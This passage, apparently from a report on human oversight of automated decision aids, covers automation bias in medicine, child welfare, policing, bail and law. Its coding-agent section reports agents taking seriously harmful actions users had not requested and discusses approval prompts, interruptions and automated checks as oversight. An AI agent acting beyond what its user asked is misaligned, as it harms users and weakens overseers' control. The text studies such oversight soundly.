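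Doctors perform too few ordinary examinations to measure this reliably in one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a single doctor's detection rate from 28% to 22%, researchers would need about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. Testing doctors on recorded videos in which experts had already located every growth would yield results much faster, since one session could include dozens of growths. But the videos would test only whether a doctor notices what is on the screen, not how well she steers the camera, and doctors who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual.

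Measurements should continue after the AI is removed, as they did in Norway. If performance recovers within a few weeks, the doctors had probably stopped paying full attention, and regular days without AI might be enough to prevent that. If performance stays low, they have lost a skill and will need retraining before the hospital can rely on them as a backup.

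## What records of real decisions show: child welfare, policing and coding agents

Records of ordinary work show how people behave when nobody is testing them, but they seldom show which advice was wrong. Records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are an exception. Child welfare staff there saw wrong risk scores because of a software fault, and researchers could later work out the correct ones.

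### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20. A statistical tool calculates the score from government records to predict how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home, or how likely someone is to call about the child again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", although the worker can decline one with a supervisor's approval.

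Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it overlooked parts of some families' histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Most displayed scores were right or very close, but some removal scores were more than 12 points too low.

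| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| All calls labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Calls labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

Staff did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score met the threshold for a mandatory investigation.

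Staff avoided many omission errors. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. They did less well when the score was too high. If the inflated score was below the top range, they investigated about as often as they did for families correctly given the same score. They also investigated 57% of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label, but they might have investigated many of these anyway, since most of the errors were small and the correct scores were probably not far below the cutoff.

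De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the allegation and open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The screen showed a score without the facts behind it. Displaying those facts might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records.

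The study is good evidence that staff used information besides the score, but it doesn't show that they noticed the errors. A worker who decided from the call and the file, and barely glanced at the score, would produce the same pattern. The errors also weren't random. A false zero could affect only families who had something in those records, so when it lowered a score, the file often contained a visible reason to investigate. The study also can't show whether staff would catch a misleading score that the tool had calculated correctly, because the researchers counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the tool should have displayed.

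US immigration officers adjusted much less when their tool changed. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, the tool they used to decide whom to detain stopped recommending release in June 2017, and recommendations to detain became much more common. Officers who judged each case for themselves should have overridden many more of these recommendations. Their override rate rose only slightly, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. The hotline staff also needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory labels, but they rejected about a third of them.

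### What a 95% acceptance rate hides

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software adds up the weighted answers to assign one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much police protection the woman gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers keep the computed level in 95% of cases and concludes that they are delegating their agency to the system.

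Eticas and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) both take the 95% figure from a 2014 study. Eticas names the study's author as Zurita Bayona. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about VioGén by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists Zurita Bayona as a collaborator, so the figure seems to come from someone close to the system, not from a critic. Spain's Interior Ministry told elDiario.es that the audit lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk evaluations. That may be a fair complaint about the interviews, but the 95% did not come from them. A bigger problem is that the figure describes a much earlier version of the system, since Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced a new protocol, VioGén-2.

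Even when the figure was current, it could not show whether officers trusted the score for good reasons or failed to check it, which is true of any acceptance rate. In Spain, the officer also fills in the questionnaire. If she thinks a woman is in danger and marks a doubtful risk factor as present, her judgment has already influenced the level, so she doesn't need to override it. Eticas says officers can only raise the level, so an officer who thinks it is too high has to leave it unchanged.

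Five percent may also be a large share, because only about 6% of active cases were at medium risk or above at the end of 2015. Eticas says women get specific protection measures at those levels. The 5% of cases that officers raised could have included most of these women, or none of them if officers only moved cases from "unappreciated" to "low".

An override can be negligent, so a count of overrides can overstate how often people exercised careful judgment. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as "low". The officers lowered it to "unappreciated" without making further inquiries, and in 2020 a court ruled against the Interior Ministry for failing to protect her properly. The case suggests that officers could lower a risk level at the time,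 whatever the rule was later.

To tell trust from neglect, the police would need to know what happened to the women afterwards. Researchers who built an earlier version of the questionnaire followed 3,907 women for five to seven months to see who suffered new violence. They could do this again and separate the cases in which officers kept the level from those in which they raised it. Among women who were attacked again after an officer had kept a low level, a review of the files could show how often the officer already had evidence of greater danger. A high share would point to neglect rather than to attacks that were hard for anyone to foresee.

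Results for the raised cases would be harder to interpret. If nobody attacks a woman after an officer raises her risk level, the officer may have been wrong about the danger, or the extra protection may have worked. It would be unethical to test this by withholding protection from a comparison group. Outsiders could not do even the simpler analysis as of 2024. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked and had refused an outside audit.

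### Outcomes that nobody can observe

In most field records, the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. In Allegheny County, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but lower than it should have been. For other families with scores in that range, they opened a case after 15% of visits. This suggests that the hotline staff had good reasons for investigating despite the score. But no social worker visited the families that staff decided not to investigate, so nobody knows how many of them needed help.

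Bail decisions have the same problem. In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends, and recommends release or detention. When a judge overrides a recommendation to detain, the records show whether the defendant then missed court or was arrested again, but when she overrides a recommendation to release, nobody can learn what the defendant would have done.

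In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested how much their results for judges in a large mid-Atlantic city depended on assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all of these defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

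To narrow this range, they used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released more of them than others. The method works in three steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Take a judge who releases 75% of her defendants. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 75% with the lowest risk scores.
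2. Estimate how that low-scoring group would behave if everyone in it went free. Suppose that strict judges release 80% of the group, and 14% of those released misbehave. Lenient judges release 90%, and 16% misbehave. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 18%.
3. Compare this with the judge's own record. If 20% of the people she released misbehaved, her choices were two percentage points worse than the algorithm's.

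Keeping the release rate the same matters, since a judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient. Her leniency reflects different values and does not show that she is worse at predicting who will misbehave.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

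The estimates depend on extrapolating beyond the judges' actual behaviour, although Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for everyone else. They also assumed that judges care only about misconduct. The law in this city requires that, but a judge who quietly made allowances for a defendant's sick child would look unskilled. The results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, so such allowances are less likely to explain most of the gap.

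The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an inspector could not have identified them from their acceptance rates. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

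Most of these judges had a discrimination problem in Guo and colleagues' sense, meaning they overrode the advice in the wrong cases. Forbidding overrides would have reduced misconduct on average, but it would also have eliminated the gains from judges who did better than the algorithm.

### Following advice for reasons other than accuracy

Judges can also change how often they follow an algorithm even when its accuracy stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A formula based on the accuracy of the judge and the algorithm would not have predicted this shift.

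Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. A judge might therefore follow the advice without believing it is especially accurate.

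People may also follow advice because it agrees with a prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in survey experiments that showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

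In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this *selective adherence*. The effect did not differ significantly between predictions from the algorithm and those from the human expert, so it does not seem to depend on special trust in machines.

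These participants were not officials. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they again found no general deference to the algorithm, but also no selective adherence. A scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had recently shaken the Dutch government, and the researchers suggest it made officials more alert to that danger. The evidence that officials follow advice selectively is therefore weaker than the evidence that people in general do.

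Field records are mixed on whether people respond to a tool's advice differently depending on race. After Allegheny County adopted its tool, staff investigated more of the families with very high scores, and the increase was only slightly larger for white children than for Black children. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An overall acceptance rate would not show such a difference, so anyone monitoring reviewers should calculate the rate separately for each group.

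### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Someone using a coding agent may have to make hundreds of small decisions in a day. Claude Code, which the analysts in the farming trial used, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and next stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

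Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, while new users who approve every step have little need to interrupt because the agent already stops for each approval.

Approving an action gives a person control only if she might refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Like the Spanish 95%, this figure is ambiguous, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. A better test replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so switching off the requests at that later point would have removed a safeguard that caught about one dangerous command in 20. However, the testers were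 not working on their own projects, and people who have something to lose may be more careful.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. A plan covers many actions, and a programmer may have firm views about how to build a feature but none about the command that lists the files in a folder. Someone who reads the plan carefully and then lets the agent carry it out may influence the result more than someone who approves 100 commands unread. But rejecting plans does not prove that users think independently, because the analysts in the farming trial discussed their choices with the agent and still mostly adopted its preferences.

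The rise in interruptions is limited evidence of control. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users, and may have interrupted more from the start. In a sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

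Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, and a turn may contain more actions when the agent does not have to stop for approval. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as new users' turns, their interruption rate of 9% per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than new users' 5%.

Interrupting also works only if the person is watching and the damage is reversible. A user can stop an agent halfway through a bad redesign and restore the old version, but she may not notice that it is deleting a database until it has finished. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For those few actions, asking for approval beforehand can prevent harm that monitoring would catch too late, provided that somebody reads the request.

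In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the test, so it was a far better safeguard than the testers. But it does not give the user more influence, because software now makes decisions that were, at least formally, hers.

Approval logs will become even less useful for measuring human control as this setting spreads. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) discuss three other ways to oversee agents: checking their work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. To measure whether any of these works, a company would have to count how many harmful actions people stop, reverse or discover in time. Anthropic has published figures that come close to counting the failures. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with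 manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two settings, and the figures exclude unflagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each setting and what they were working on.

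## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Several laws make a company's duties depend on whether a person really takes part in a decision. For example, a ban on automated decisions may cover a lender whose staff merely pass on a computed score, but not one whose staff judge each application. Lawmakers therefore have to describe what counts as real involvement, and companies have a reason to spend as little as they can on meeting that description.

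### A duty to enable awareness

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that puts such a system on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The European Commission's official online copy of the provision, *Article 14*, shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this wording.

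Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system (the *deployer*) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that automation bias is the only one it names. They object that the Act places the duty concerning awareness of this bias on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and whether staff have to answer for their decisions, and all of these can affect automation bias. They think courts could read the deployer's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people as including awareness of the bias, though the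 article does not mention it.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider could not comply with Article 14 just by putting a warning in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The cockpit experiments partly support this argument. Even training people about automation bias did not reduce omission errors, so a reviewer who knows about the bias can still miss problems that the aid misses.

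Providers could also overcorrect by making a system express doubt about everything it produces. The system's overseers may then reject good advice, which would harm the deployer and the people the decisions affect. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that EU lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they prefer human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines.

### Proving that a reviewer was biased

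A breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, but an authority would first have to prove the breach. This is hard because awareness is a state of mind, and one can seldom tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Re-enacting the reviewer's work as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, including how long each decision took. Such records would be more useful for exposing neglect than for ruling it out. A reviewer who approves a 40-page file in four seconds can't have read it, but a reviewer may also keep a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

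Some decisions also lack an agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, the provider of a hiring system treats its selections as fair if every group's success rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts the selection may have deferred to the system, or may have sensibly judged that a difference of one person means little. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's 80% figure, so an expert could not simply mark her decision as an error.

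Article 14 may not apply to some systems. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system meant only to support people may still influence them. The provider must still register such a system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement, but the law firm Cooley reports that lawmakers refused.

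### Technical standards and a late start

The Act leaves the details to technical standards. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight. It has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, but together they take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until October. The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it may do little about the working conditions that Laux and Ruschemeier worry about.

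A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can check whether its staff catch them. The guide doesn't set a pass mark for this test. In one of its examples, a system for managing insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one.

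AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because in real work they could harm someone. The restriction is sensible, but it probably means the results overstate how well staff perform in everyday work. Staff may concentrate harder during a test, and errors may be easier to catch because a test has to contain many more of them than a good system makes.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly.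 However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system for years without any duty under Article 14.

The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support this understanding.

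### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company might expect to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks, had argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. According to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, accepting this argument would leave a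 gap in protection, because the agency could call its score mere preparation for the bank's decision.

The judgment relied on the fact that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. This resembles an acceptance rate, but only for low scores. A bank might also turn down many applicants with high scores for other reasons, so its overall rate of accepting the scores could be unremarkable even if it refused everyone with a low score. Looking at low scores separately is therefore better than relying on the single figures that organisations usually publish.

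It still does not show whether the score influenced a bank's staff or they simply agreed with it, because they may have seen the same unpaid debts in the applicants' files and reached the same conclusion alone. That is less likely where staff have little information besides the score. A bank could support a claim that its staff reach the same conclusions alone by having them judge some applications before they see the score.

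Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the consequences fall on the agency as well as the lender. SCHUFA's legal position thus depends on how much its customers rely on its scores, and it may not know how much they do. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. According to Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied.

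Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the AI Act does not protect a company from Article 22. A bank could train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and give them full power to overrule the score. If the score still determined the outcome in practice, the decision could count as automated.

### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not qualify.

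Whether a human reviewer was meaningfully involved in a decision matters less in Britain than in the EU, because Britain now allows most automated decisions that do not use sensitive data such as health records. A company that makes a significant automated decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person review it.

Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, written under the earlier rules, gives a better idea of the evidence a company would need. It says reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it together with other information. It also advises companies to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show that they really assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a reasonable way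 to use an acceptance rate, since a high rate is a reason to investigate but not proof of inadequate review. A reviewer who agrees with a good aid 98% of the time could still show that her review was adequate by producing her notes on individual cases.

California's rules come from its privacy regulator and took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for it. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and in many cases let them opt out. The requirements apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

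- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employer who wanted to stay outside the rules would therefore need evidence that its recruiters understood the scores, opened the applications and could reject the ranking. Opening the applications is the most demanding condition because recruiters must actually do it, not only be able to. But the condition sets no minimum time, so a business could argue that a quick look at each application was a review.

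An earlier California draft also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. In 2025 the regulator dropped that provision, which was close to the SCHUFA test. If a recruiter reads every application but nearly always follows the AI's ranking, California would probably count that as human involvement, whereas under the SCHUFA reasoning the ranking itself could count as the decision.

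Reviewers can also meet all three conditions of the Californian definition while the AI heavily influences them. The analysts in the farming trial would probably have met the conditions, even though they mostly adopted the agent's randomly assigned preferences.

### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers automation bias when deciding whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is not a device, and its maker does not need the FDA's permission to sell it. To qualify for this exemption, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, so an aid that marks mammograms is a device however carefully radiologists check its marks. Doctors must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the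 software.

In 2022 guidance, the FDA used research on automation bias to interpret this law. It reasoned that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives one answer than on software that offers several options, and that they rely on it more when they have no time to consider other information. Software could therefore avoid regulation if it listed possible treatments for a doctor to choose from, but not if it named a single treatment or warned of an emergency such as sepsis.

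A revision in January 2026 relaxed the first part. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that recommends only that option, as long as it meets the other conditions. Urgent decisions still count against an exemption. The change removes an incentive to pad a list with treatments that no doctor should choose. But it relies on the software to identify when only one option is appropriate, which is one of the judgments the doctor is supposed to check.

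The countdown did not increase the pathologists' negative consultations, so the evidence on time pressure is weaker than the rule suggests. A stronger reason for the rule is that a doctor who has no time to read the basis of a recommendation cannot review it, whatever her psychological tendencies.

### Conditions without numbers

| Rule | What it examines | What follows if human involvement is too weak |
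|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Design for effective oversight; reviewers' competence, training, authority and support | Possible fine |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Whether the final decision draws strongly on the score | Ban, with exceptions |
| UK law | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Safeguards for the person affected |
| California | Ability to interpret, actual review, authority | Notice, explanation and often an opt-out |
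| FDA | Whether a doctor can review the basis, including whether there is time | The software is regulated as a device |

None of these rules sets a minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch or how often they must override the system's advice. The AI Act does set other numbers, such as the six months for keeping logs. It also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. If each person would reject 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would reject 84% of them. The second person adds much less if both trust the system for the same reason. National or EU law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers two checks disproportionate.

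The Act requires an AI system's provider to document the system's expected accuracy, including for particular groups of people, but it does not require anyone to document the accuracy of the person who is supposed to catch the system's errors.

There are good reasons not to put a single number in a law. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that overseeing a self-driving car takes sustained vigilance, while overseeing a hiring tool may require training in ethics. They add that tests of real oversight are expensive, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that a company might have to repeat the tests whenever its software or staff changed.

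A badly chosen threshold could also do harm. Suppose a law required reviewers to override at least 10% of recommendations from an aid that was right 95% of the time. Even a reviewer who found every error would have to override at least as many correct recommendations, and so would be no more accurate than the aid.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects to the focus on one person and one system. She argues that professionals keep their judgment partly by consulting and disagreeing with colleagues, and that confident machine output may lead them to do so less. A reviewer's test score would not show whether this was happening.

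Critics reply that a company can satisfy flexible rules on paper. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always claim afterwards that it chose the best one. A checklist can show that a stop button exists and that someone has told the reviewer about automation bias, but not that she would notice a wrong output. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked for evidence of human oversight often point to an organisational chart.

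AI agents make this problem worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act assumes people stand between a system and its effects, whereas an agent may take a long series of actions with little supervision. Many agents are also not classed as high-risk under the Act, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. So Article 14 would usually not apply to an ordinary coding agent, even if its user approves nearly every request without reading it.

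Both sides leave room for compromise. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing people's performance if the checklist is inconclusive. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements can change as evidence improves. They call testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

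Tests would still need a pass mark, and choosing one is a separate problem. Under the Spanish guide, a hospital whose doctors caught 90% of the forced errors and one whose doctors caught 30% could both report that they had done the recommended exercise.

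## Testing a prediction: the dispute over degrees of automation

A pass mark for human reviewers is a prediction. If a hospital counts review as a safeguard only when its doctors catch 70% of forced errors, it is predicting that doctors who pass will also catch real errors next year, with other patients and perhaps with updated software. Researchers have seldom tested general claims of this kind on professionals, but they have tested the claim that the more a machine does, the worse people cope when it fails. The dispute over that test shows what anyone proposing a threshold would have to settle beforehand.

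### Eighteen experiments and a boundary

Automation can take over different parts of a job. In a hospital, it can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver it through a pump. It can also do more or less of each part. Software might list three treatments for a doctor to choose from, or start one unless she vetoes it. The *degree of automation* is higher when the machine handles later parts of the job or leaves the person less to do within a part.

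In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens (co-author of the 70% line) and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation by degree and by how well people did with them, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical), and averaged the results across experiments.

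| Outcome | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and worsen performance after a breakdown. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain that they call this pattern the lumberjack effect because higher trees fall harder. The pooled analysis counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness, so its evidence on automation bias is combined with other measures.

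The pattern looked much stronger in six of the experiments, which compared versions that only gathered or analysed information with versions that also recommended or chose actions. The average agreement in these was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. A designer might treat the step from analysing information to recommending actions as a threshold, and let the machine diagnose but leave the choice of action to a person.

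The evidence for it is weaker than −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin research group ran both. The team also found the boundary by searching the finished results for anything that might explain why some experiments showed the pattern more strongly, including training, expertise, the number of tasks and screen design. The boundary is a good hypothesis for a new experiment, but it could not be tested on the same data used to find it.

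### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments tested anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning see little support here for applying the prediction to complex work, though there is equally little evidence against it.

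Jamieson and Skraaning had better data from Norway's Halden Reactor Project, which studies nuclear control rooms. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes two experiments from 2002 with software that guides operators through plant procedures and can carry out some of the steps itself. In one, automating the procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they were free to ignore the software.

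The other experiment was more realistic. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant, at four degrees of automation from manual upwards. While they tested the system that relieves pressure in the reactor, a valve failed to close and the software could not continue. The crews had to find the fault and shut a second valve to contain it.

If the prediction applied to these crews, the ones with more automation should have handled this worse. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning report no such effect and no effect on workload. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction.

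### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not. Their main objection was that the valve failed while the software kept working. Working software may well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, so good performance would not contradict the prediction. In their view, a proper test would have removed the software, or made it suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical problem.

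Skraaning and Jamieson replied in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation incidents to argue that such a definition is too narrow. Automation can mislead a pilot while working exactly as its designers intended, for example when a broken sensor feeds it false data. That seems right, and a prediction that ignored such cases would be of little use to an airline. But the Halden software stopped working, so the crews had no false advice to follow. The experiment therefore does not show that licensed operators resist automation bias, whoever is right about the general prediction.

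The measure of awareness is also open to doubt. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the questionnaire detected differences between scenarios. It evidently measures something, but not necessarily what a crew knew at the moment of the failure.

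The experiment was also small. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two degrees of automation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times as large as the typical variation between crews in that difference. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, calculated that the enlarged analysis had 94% power, and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect less likely. A designer would still need a confidence interval to know how large a decline is consistent with the data, because the p-values don't show this.

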